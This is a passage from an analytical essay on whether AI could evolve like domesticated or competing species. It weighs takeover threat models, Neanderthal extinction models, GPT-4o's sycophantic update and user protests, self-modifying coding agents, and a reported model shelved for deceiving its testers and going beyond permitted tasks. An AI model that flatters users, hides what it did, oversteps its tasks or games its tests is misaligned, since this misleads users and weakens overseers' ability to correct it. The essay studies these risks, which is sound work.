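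Their main objection was that farmers never had to select for the ability to escape, while AI developers are selecting for intelligence. Boudry's best reply is that chess programs have improved for decades and now beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. Greater ability at a task therefore doesn't always bring a wish to escape.

But chess programs are unusually safe because, as Boudry points out in his own paper with Friederich, they don't know what they are, how people trained them or how they affect the world. He and Friederich also say that developers have strong incentives to build systems that do understand these things, because such systems will be much more powerful. An AI that knows what a server is and how its operators check on it has some of the knowledge it would need to escape, even if nobody has given it a reason to. Animal breeding doesn't answer the objection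 either, since domestication has changed animals' mental abilities only slightly, according to the review of animals kept for fur. The objection therefore still stands, though it concerns AI's future abilities more than its motives.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also argued that *The selfish machine* assumes too much central control. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues thought this looked more like an ecosystem than a farm, because thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors all choose what to copy.

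Boudry replied that farming was like this too. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate decisions of thousands of people, many with no breeding plan. He added that breeders with different tastes pull a species in different directions, which makes it less likely that every lineage will turn out selfish.

He is right that having many breeders differs from having none. But this reply partly gives up the claim of foresight on which the argument he makes with Friederich depends. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. The more AI development resembles unconscious selection, the less we can rely on anyone having thought about the result.

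Variety is also less comforting if one dangerous lineage would be enough for a takeover. Suppose a thousand groups are altering models, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one that copies itself and resists deletion. It is very unlikely that most groups will produce such a model, but the chance that at least one will is about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, and the true risk could be far smaller. But Boudry's argument shows only that AIs are unlikely to all become dangerous together and in the same way.

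### Breeding for bad purposes

The next objection is that after a company releases a docile model, each further stage of selection could undo some of the company's work. Social media platforms may favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters or break into computers.

Boudry accepts that this could happen but denies that it would be blind evolution. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and we blame the companies, not the cigarettes. Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry compares this to saying that a poodle's genes manipulate us by making it fluffy. The description is possible, but it adds nothing once we know that people like fluffy dogs.

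This is a good answer to the claim that such systems would be selfish, but a much weaker answer to the claim that they would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich had already said that domesticated systems can be dangerous. Breeding software for some criminal purposes would also help produce the traits that both sides fear. A person who breeds software to avoid detection is still a breeder, but if the software escapes, it will already be good at surviving.

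### Failures that breeders can't see

The July reply also repeated the warning that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that all breeders worked this way until recently. For thousands of years, people chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes.

Breeders succeeded, but they also had accidents. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Such a variety would make some people ill, and growers could then stop planting it. Breeders could learn from such failures because they were small. Learning from failures would be a poor way to discover that an AI system attempts a takeover once in a million uses. Boudry grants that judging AI by its behaviour is "not without risk", and his reply answers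 this objection less well than any of the others.

AI developers have some advantages over dog breeders. They can test a model in thousands of invented situations, correct it directly instead of breeding a new generation, and examine some of what happens inside it. However, an AI may be trying to pass its tests, which the foxes were not, so its good behavior could be harder to trust.

Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI that was already selfish, and understood how people were selecting it, would hide its selfishness. But they say this objection is nearly circular, because the selfishness has to exist before the AI has any reason to hide it. For deception to evolve, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

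The Avida programs that stopped copying during tests suggest that the circle is easier to break than this. They had no motives to conceal, and the test itself favoured the deceptive ones. Unlike commercial models, though, these programs were already reproducing by themselves, so the two cases are not a close match. Instrumental convergence could also produce the original selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper.

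Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models when they find them deceiving people, so deception currently makes a model less likely to survive in its existing form. This does create pressure towards honesty, but only against deception that the companies find.

### How close and how bad

In April, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years to infect animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. The three researchers replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people had known how new animal diseases reach humans and could have done more to stop them. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they acknowledged that this was not yet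 evolution.

Boudry is right about the virus, but the point may not carry over to AI. A virus can become good at spreading only through selection. An AI could learn to break into computers because its makers wanted a skilled programmer, then use that ability to spread even though it never evolved to do so.

The reply also appealed to the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle has a bad record because people who apply it tend to ignore the harm that caution does. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He is more sympathetic to precautions against irreversible catastrophes,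 and he supports the researchers' proposal to ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves, even though he disagrees with them about how close the danger is.

Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually anyway, by accident or because someone wants it to. He thinks the result would probably resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite usually needs its host, and an AI with its own power and hardware would not need people in the same way.

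In a footnote, Boudry mentions one exception, which is that humans drove several species of very large animals to extinction late in the last ice age. He thinks this case is different because a uniquely intelligent species was competing with stupid animals, while feral AIs would have to compete with AIs that remained on our side. People would rely on those AIs to be clever enough to defeat the feral ones but still docile enough to obey, a combination no animal breeder has ever had to produce.

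## What the extinction of other human species shows

The large animals in Boudry's footnote were not the only ones to disappear after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Several other kinds of human did too, and the second species argument gets much of its force from them. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and at least six other kinds of human were alive during some of that time:

| Kind of human | Where | Latest known evidence | How good the evidence is |
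|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo naledi* | South Africa | About 240,000 years ago | Many bones, but all from one cave system |
| *Homo erectus* | Java, by the end | About 110,000 years ago | Skulls and leg bones from one riverside site |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Philippines | More than 50,000 years ago | A few teeth and small bones from one cave |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | Bones to about 60,000 years ago, stone tools to about 50,000 | The late finds all come from one cave |
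| Denisovans | Asia | Between about 50,000 and 30,000 years ago | A small number of fossils, plus DNA |
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia | About 40,000 years ago | Hundreds of sites and several good genomes |

We know that *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, because living people carry some of their DNA. Nobody has found evidence that it met *Homo naledi* or *Homo erectus*, which may have died out for reasons that had nothing to do with us. The two island species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*, disappear at roughly the time *Homo sapiens* was spreading through the region, which suggests that we may have played a part. But a species known from a single cave may have survived for thousands of years after its last fossil there. Only the Neanderthal record is detailed enough to test explanations for the extinction.

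### Dates, numbers and DNA

Neanderthals lived in Europe for about 350,000 years. Researchers once dated the last of them, in southern Spain, to around 30,000 years ago. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) reports that later researchers attributed those dates to contamination by modern carbon and dated the youngest Neanderthal sites to about 41,000 to 42,000 years ago. A 40,000-year-old bone has lost more than 99 percent of its radioactive carbon, so if 1 percent of the carbon in a sample is modern, the bone will appear about 33,000 years old. Some researchers still think a few Neanderthals survived later in southern Iberia. *Homo sapiens* was widespread in Europe by about 45,000 years ago, so the two species overlapped there for a few thousand years. They overlapped for longer in the Middle East.

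There were never many Neanderthals. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 5,000 to 70,000 in total. Geneticists estimate an "effective" population of only 3,000 to 3,900, which is the size of an idealized, freely mixing population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one did. *Homo sapiens* was probably more numerous, though estimates vary enormously.

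About 1 to 2 percent of the DNA of people with ancestry outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. In 2004, *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* used a detailed simulation to argue that the two populations had interbred very rarely, if at all. Six years later, geneticists published a Neanderthal genome and found traces of it in living people. This is a reason to be cautious about the models below.

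### Competition for the same resources

Many explanations start from the observation that both species lived in much the same way. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, compared the locations of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches. Ecologists usually describe this kind of rivalry with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. For two populations, A and B:

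dA/dt = r × A × (1 − (A + b × B) / K<sub>A</sub>)

dB/dt = r × B × (1 − (B + b × A) / K<sub>B</sub>)

The left-hand side is the rate at which a population grows or shrinks, and r is its growth rate when nothing holds it back. K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment could support without the rival population. The competition coefficient, b, measures niche overlap. If b is 1, each rival uses as much of what the first population needs as one of that population's own members does, and if b is 0.5, each rival uses half as much.

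Suppose species A has a carrying capacity of 100 and species B has one of 110, perhaps because B wastes less meat. If they depend on exactly the same resources, A shrinks whenever the two populations together exceed 100, but B keeps growing until they reach 110. Between those totals, B grows while A shrinks, so a ten percent advantage is enough for B to reach 110 and A to die out.

Now suppose b is 0.5. Both populations stop changing when A + 0.5 × B = 100 and B + 0.5 × A = 110, which happens when A is 60 and B is 80. They can coexist indefinitely, although A is 40 percent smaller than it would be alone.

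A survives as long as b is smaller than K<sub>A</sub> divided by K<sub>B</sub>, which here is about 0.91. The larger B's advantage, the less overlap A can survive. If B's carrying capacity were 300, A would die out at any overlap above one third. This result does not depend on B being intelligent or knowing that A exists.

### Advantages in culture and in finding food

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) added culture to these equations in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. They assumed that larger populations produce more innovations, such as better tools, and that these raise the number of people a region can support. A population can then settle at either a small size with simple tools or a large size with sophisticated ones. They gave both species equal learning ability and found that a small group of modern humans with a higher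 level of culture could still drive out a larger Neanderthal population. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed.

In Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Marcus Feldman says there was presumably a lot of violence, since people can use a hand axe to destroy as well as to build. This is his guess and not a result of the model, because the equations don't distinguish between Neanderthals who starved and those who were killed.

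The model shows that a cultural advantage could have been enough, but not that *Homo sapiens* had one. Most archaeologists think it did, and a sizable minority disagree. If the majority is right, the Neanderthals may not be an example of a less intelligent species losing to a more intelligent one. AI systems might accumulate culture too, so this doesn't make the comparison with AI more comforting. But in the model, better tools automatically allow the population to grow, whereas every new copy of an AI system needs hardware.

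The climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* on a map of the last ice age, with changing temperature, rainfall and vegetation. The two species competed for the same food, and a small fraction interbred. He could switch each process on or off to see whether the Neanderthals still disappeared when and where the fossils suggest. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) reports that abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction overall. He could reproduce a realistic extinction only by making *Homo sapiens* considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food. *Simulating Neanderthal extinction*, a conference abstract from the same year, had given interbreeding a larger role and climate none, so the relative importance of the lesser causes seems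 to depend on details of the work.

Timmermann also points out that Neanderthals had survived in Eurasia for 300,000 years, through many changes of climate, and vanished around the time modern humans arrived. This is probably the best simple argument that *Homo sapiens* contributed to their extinction. But in his model, *Homo sapiens* needs only an advantage at getting food, and Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) lists better hunting, higher birth rates and stronger immune systems, which have nothing to do with intelligence, as possible reasons for our success. On this account, the Neanderthals' extinction is a warning about any rival that is better at getting a scarce resource both sides need.

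Some researchers think competition with modern humans is accepted too readily as the explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. An earlier study found that a huge volcanic eruption had not killed off the Neanderthals and attributed their extinction to modern humans instead. According to Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, the palaeontologist Clive Finlayson called this the "default argument" and objected that ruling out one natural cause is not evidence of competition. Timmermann's evidence is stronger because he compared several causes in one model, but he also assumed that the two species wanted the same food.

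### Replacement without any advantage

*Homo sapiens* might also have replaced the Neanderthals without being better at anything. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models Europe as a fixed number of territories, each with one band. When a band dies out at random, a copy of another band, chosen without regard to species, takes its place. Occasionally, a band from Africa takes it instead.

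If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always disappear in the end, even if neither species has an advantage. Once the Neanderthals lost their last territory, none were left elsewhere to return, but whenever modern humans failed in Europe, more could come from Africa. This is like two people betting on fair coin tosses when one of them is given another coin whenever he runs out, so only the other can go broke for good.

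Kolodny and Feldman found that modern humans would probably have replaced Neanderthals even if bands had also migrated from Europe into Africa, because the African population was larger. If Africa held twice as many bands as Europe, the odds in modern humans' favour would be close to four to one, since a larger population sends out more migrants and is also harder for incoming migrants to take over.

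They compared the time that replacement by chance would take with an overlap of 12,000 years in Europe and the Middle East combined. For a population of 5,000 in bands of 50, chance would take too long only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. They claim that the replacement alone doesn't prove that one species had an advantage, but they don't deny that the species differed in ways that affected survival.

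Shultz and colleagues disagree. In their simulation, 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands stood in a line and competed only at the border. With equal fitness, each side replaced the other about half the time. When modern humans won 52 percent of the contests instead of 50, they almost always replaced the Neanderthals. Replacement by chance was also very slow. For it to finish within 10,000 years, bands would have had to last only four years on average, too short a time to raise a child. If bands lasted 20 years, it would have taken about 50,000 years.

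This is a serious objection, but its force depends on how the bands were arranged. Two populations that meet only at a single border have few chances to replace each other, whereas in Kolodny and Feldman's main model a band from anywhere in Europe could fill a gap. The real situation must have been in between. Shultz and colleagues also argue that one-way migration amounts to a fitness advantage, because something must explain why modern humans could move into Neanderthal territory but not the reverse. This seems right if the reason was ability, but less so if Africa could simply support more people.

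They add that modern humans replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans and archaic populations in Africa, and that the probability of winning three fair coin tosses in a row is only one in eight. An event with that probability is not very surprising. If *Homo sapiens* was also more numerous each time, its chance of winning was more than one half each time.

If chance and migration were enough to replace the Neanderthals, their extinction is almost no evidence about the effects of intelligence. It would still show that one population can displace another without hostility, intention or superior ability. AI systems do resemble a population replenished by migration, because developers can release another model whenever one fails. But the comparison is limited, because employers don't fill vacancies at random and new people keep entering the workforce however many jobs software has taken.

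### Small numbers and absorption

Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without *Homo sapiens* to see whether small numbers alone could have caused their extinction. The simulations covered populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years, with birth and death rates based on those of recent hunter-gatherers. Skeletons from El Sidrón in Spain show anomalies that suggest inbreeding, but in the simulations inbreeding by itself threatened only populations of about 50.

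Allee effects were much more dangerous. These are the problems that animals have when there are too few of them, such as difficulty finding mates. Vaesen and colleagues modeled the share of women who give birth each year as p × N / (N + A), where p is the share in a large population, N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. With p at one third, or a birth every three years, and A at 301, a population of 1,000 has a birth rate of about one quarter, or a birth every four years. Many hunter-gatherers have births that far apart, but in the model this was enough to make all ten simulated populations die out. The birth rate also falls further as the population shrinks, reaching about 21 percent when 500 people are left.

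Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals, so this is only a possibility. It also doesn't explain the timing, since Neanderthal numbers had been low for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have hastened the extinction, without competing with Neanderthals, by settling between their groups and cutting them off from one another. *Living on the edge*, which uses another demographic model, finds that a fall of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children would have led to extinction within 2,000 years. It treats violence as an unlikely general cause because Neanderthals lived so far apart that fighting could have wiped them out only locally.

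This explanation doesn't fit AI well, because more than eight billion people have no trouble finding one another. Two parts of it still apply. A newcomer can do the most damage by breaking up the connections a population depends on, and the damage in any one year can be small.

The Neanderthals might also have been absorbed into our species through interbreeding. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) assumes that small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities and had children there, with no advantage for either side. If newcomers make up a fraction x of the community each time, the Neanderthal share of its gene variants after n rounds is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>. When x is 5 percent, that share falls to roughly half a percent after about 100 rounds, which would take around 10,000 years at one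 round per century.

The arithmetic is sound, but it implies that the last Neanderthals should have been mostly *Homo sapiens* by ancestry. A late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2 percent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with their model and suggest that gene flow was uneven, leaving a few isolated groups unmixed. That could be true, but it treats the best late evidence as an exception. If absorption did play a large part, "extinct" is misleading, and the closest parallel would be people merging with AI rather than losing a struggle against it.

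### How far people and AI need the same things

In *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) added space to the culture model and found that the two species would have lived alongside each other for a long time unless their niches overlapped almost completely. How much the niches of people and AI overlap depends on the resource.

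AI systems and humans overlap least in their need for land, since a data centre takes up far less space than the farms that feed a city. This would change if AI systems used vastly more power and someone covered farmland with solar panels to supply it.

People and AI already share energy, since homes and data centres draw on the same grids. In Noema in 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers called AI's carbon emissions minuscule compared with those of construction and transport, and expected efficiency to keep improving. Their estimate is a poor guide to a future with many more data centres. But people can build more power stations, whereas Neanderthals could not increase the supply of reindeer.

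For paid work the overlap is large, and developers are trying to increase it. The equations suggest that if the available hardware could do ten times as much of some kind of work as all the people who now do it, people would disappear from that work at any overlap above 0.1. However, the equations treat work as a fixed stock, like a herd. Workers produce things and spend money, so more of them can mean more work to do, and customers may prefer a human nurse or musician even when a machine is cheaper.

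Losing a job to software doesn't kill a person the way losing its food kills an animal. But most people pay for their food and electricity, so losing paid work could leave them without these resources even if they never competed with AI for them directly. Whether that happens will depend on who owns the machines and how governments distribute the income from them.

Richards and his co-authors think AI depends on people and so doesn't compete with them. This would reverse the sign of one coefficient in the equations, since more people would mean more AI. They accept that an AI might no longer need us if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without people, but they think such an economy is far off.

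### Whether intelligence brings dominance

Elephants never came to dominate beetles, but the two had little to compete over. Apes and monkeys often eat the same fruit, so they are a better test of whether the cleverer species wins. Apes are generally cleverer, yet monkeys are far more numerous and widespread, partly because they breed faster.

Our species wasn't always dominant either. *Homo sapiens* reached the Middle East more than 100,000 years ago, but Amadei and colleagues note that those populations seem to have died out, and Neanderthals lived in the region afterwards. The early migrants had brains about as large as ours, so for most of our history, having a human brain was not enough to displace even our closest relatives.

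Many researchers conclude that modern humans replaced Neanderthals because of their accumulated culture. Kolodny and Feldman are also cautious about this conclusion. In the Middle East, the two species' stone tools are indistinguishable before the replacement. In Europe, the burst of art and new tools came at about the time the species met, or later, so it could have resulted from modern humans' expansion rather than caused it. Modern humans also settled much of Asia and Australia 10,000 to 20,000 years before the full range of these innovations appears there.

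Intelligence still matters, because culture requires minds that can learn from one another, and no other animal has anything close to human culture. But the history suggests that intelligence brings power slowly and only in combination with other things, such as large numbers, tools and ways of passing on knowledge. An AI could acquire these much faster than our ancestors did, so their long delay is not a reason to expect a similar delay with AI.

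Richards and his co-authors go further and deny that intelligence is the key factor in extinctions. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing the climate or its habitat. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. The brown tree snake reached Guam by ship in the mid-twentieth century and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds by eating them.

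They then argue that AI can do none of the three at present, because it gets its resources from us, it can't physically hunt us, and we decide its effect on the climate. They grant that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but say governments should refuse to build such systems however intelligent the AI is.

The list omits disease and absorption by modern humans, both of which researchers have proposed as causes of the Neanderthals' extinction. The Devonian example also works against the paper's conclusion. If plants could cause a mass extinction without any intelligence, an AI would not have to be superintelligent or hostile to be dangerous. The plants could spread without anyone to stop them. The strongest part of the argument is therefore the claim that people still control what AI gets, but that could stop being true.

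### The extinction of large animals

The best evidence that humans can eliminate other species comes from large animals. Australia lost its giant kangaroos and the rhinoceros-sized *Diprotodon* within several thousand years of people's arrival. The Americas lost mammoths, ground sloths and many others around the end of the last ice age, not long after people spread across the two continents. New Zealand had nine species of moa, flightless birds, the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300, and all nine species were gone within about 150 years.

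Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to climate, particularly in the Americas, where the ice was melting at the same time. New Zealand is a clearer case because it had no comparable change in climate. The pattern is also less likely to be a coincidence because large animals disappeared from several separate landmasses at very different times, in each case after people arrived.

Hunters could have wiped out large animals without being especially numerous or bloodthirsty. Large animals breed slowly. If a herd of 1,000 can grow by 2 percent a year and hunters kill 3 percent, the herd shrinks by 1 percent a year and is down to its last animal in about 700 years. No hunter in that time needs to want the species gone, or to see more than a small part of its decline.

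This supports the second species argument better than the Neanderthal case does, because nobody doubts that people were more intelligent than moa or that intelligence helped them hunt. It also answers the claim that humans have dominated other animals only in modern times. Boudry replies that a uniquely intelligent species was facing animals that could not understand what was happening. That is still a good reply, but it becomes weaker as the gap between AI and people grows, and people, like the animals that died out, breed slowly.

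People killed moa mainly for food, and an AI would have no reason to kill humans for food. However, New Zealand also lost Haast's eagle, which hunted moa, even though the settlers had little reason to eat eagles and may seldom have killed one. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* describes the same process on a larger scale. *Homo sapiens* put more pressure on plant-eating animals, which triggered the loss of some of the predators that lived on them. In Europe, Neanderthals were among the first species to die out.

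## Who controls which AI systems are copied and changed

People decide how many copies of most AI systems run and how the next versions will differ, whereas the moa had no influence over how many humans there were. Boudry and Müller's group agree that AI would be dangerous if it evolved with nobody in charge, but disagree about how close that is. We can make this question more factual by asking who or what now supplies Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in success).

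Who controls copying and changes depends on the kind of system. A closed model stays on computers that its developer owns or rents, and other people use it through an app or an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An agent is a model and the program around it, which contains its instructions, its tools and often notes from earlier work. People can change this program without changing the model.

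### Variation, heredity and success

The developer's staff make most of the changes to a closed model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and each could combine many small changes that staff had tested separately. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further or merge it with another. Agents can also change themselves. In Continual Harness, a system Rana and Singh mention, an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it works.

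Heredity is easy for software because files can be copied exactly, so the main question is who can copy them. Only the developer can copy a closed model, unless someone steals the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. AI agents also pass on instructions, notes and code, much of it in plain text that other agents can read and use.

A version of an AI system succeeds when more copies of it run. The developer of a closed model decides how many copies to run, although customers and rivals influence the decision. When a model's weights are open, many thousands of people make that decision separately.

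| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies variation | The developer's staff, increasingly with help from AI | The developer, then anyone who downloads it | Programmers, users and sometimes the agent itself |
| What carries traits forward | Weights that the developer keeps | Weights that anyone can copy | The model, plus instructions, notes and code |
| Who decides which versions multiply | The developer, under pressure from customers and rivals | Everyone who chooses what to run | Whoever pays for the computers, unless the agent gets access to others |

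AI systems differ from a wild population because developers choose which ones to copy and change. But a developer under pressure from customers may end up selecting for a trait it didn't want, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o and its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the last stage of training favours answers that score well on signals such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

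OpenAI also based its decision to launch the update on users' approval. Before the launch, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

Heylighen expected this when he called flattery a more realistic worry than rebellion. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the flattery, and the model didn't need to plan it, because flattery tends to earn approval. The case also supports Boudry, since OpenAI, as the breeder, noticed the problem within three days and began restoring the old version on the fourth. But flattery is easy to see. If the update had taught GPT-4o to hide its mistakes, the same users might have been just as pleased and not noticed anything to complain about.

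Users also affected how long GPT-4o lasted. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 641 days from release to retirement, with GPT-4o as the default model for 451 of them. For nearly all of the other 190 days, it was available because of the protest.

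*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment to GPT-4o, such as companionship, in 27 percent of 1,482 posts by protesters. Other protesters had built their work around the model and complained that OpenAI had removed it without warning. Protesters aren't typical users, so the 27 percent doesn't show how common attachment is among users generally. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

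During the first protest, *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had already considered why companies might keep a model that people are attached to for longer than is technically best. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o didn't have to want to survive for this to happen. OpenAI kept it for six more months because people liked its manner, just as a gardener might keep a flower because of its colour.

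However, OpenAI remained in control. From September 2025, its system could move a sensitive conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. The company also retired GPT-4o despite further protests.

ChatGPT still offers GPT-4o's warm manner, although OpenAI has removed the model itself from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style. Some users also tried to train their own replacement at home using GPT-4o. They could do this because GPT-4o remained available through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. A company can therefore keep a model's weights secret and still lose some control over its traits, because people can train another model to imitate it. The imitation will be much less exact than a copy of the weights.

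### Agents that rewrite their own code

GPT-4o's users influenced which version survived, but OpenAI's staff made the changes. In the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe, AI agents make the changes themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result:

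1. The researchers start an archive with one simple agent that can write and edit code.
2. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely to.
3. The parent examines records of its own test performance, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. It joins the archive if it works and can still edit code.

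After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems from a test called SWE-bench, up from 20 percent. On a second test, Polyglot, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language models did not change. The agents improved the program around them, for example by having it make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, since the agents supply variation, pass on their code and leave different numbers of offspring. But people chose the tests and wrote the selection rule, which the agents could not alter. They are like a farmer who writes down which cows to breed and leaves a machine to carry out the instructions. The researchers also isolated the agents from other systems, limited their running time and recorded every agent's ancestry.

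The result then depends on how good the instructions are. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version that Zhang and colleagues used. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Selection may therefore have favoured some agents for the wrong reasons. It still produced real programming skill, as the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. Neither test measures safety, though, and Zhang and colleagues warn that bad behaviour could grow over successive generations if the tests miss it. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

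Later systems leave more of the process to the AI. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants improves, much as dairy farmers judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves, though the system keeps the original design, in which new agents descend from an archive. People can still control such a system through its goals and tests, but they decide less about how it meets them.

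### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

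This is a good example of a breeder rejecting an AI for the traits that most worry people who fear a takeover. It also happened during intense competition, which Hendrycks expects to weaken such caution. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access.

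Shelving a model also doesn't necessarily end its line. The later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour, usually cost much less than the rest, so a developer that dislikes the result has good reason to keep the base model and repeat only those stages. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 this way, it retains most of what GPT-6.1 had learned, perhaps including faults that the tests missed.

Keeping rejected variants can also help a breeder who wants better coding agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept low-scoring agents in its archive, and the ancestors of its best agent included two that had done worse than their own parents. But this means that rejecting one version may not be enough to eliminate deception.

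### When AI does the research

AI systems are also taking over some of the breeder's work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. OpenAI reports a similar trend in its products. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

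If an AI leads the research, it is less clear who the breeder is. Suppose Claude thinks of 1,000 changes to the way Anthropic trains its next model, tests them all and presents the five best to a researcher, who picks one. The researcher makes the final decision, but Claude has rejected 995 of the changes and the researcher only four. If people wrote the tests and can repeat them, they still have much of the control that Zhang and colleagues had. They have much less if Claude also wrote the tests, because a flaw in its judgement could then affect every option they see.

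Boudry and Friederich argued that guiding selection matters more than guiding variation. By that standard, an AI that decides which designs to keep is more worrying than one that proposes thousands of new ones. A single percentage for "leading" research doesn't separate how much Claude proposes from how much it decides. It also doesn't measure how often people overrule Claude, which would be better evidence of who is in charge.

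### Copies that nobody ordered

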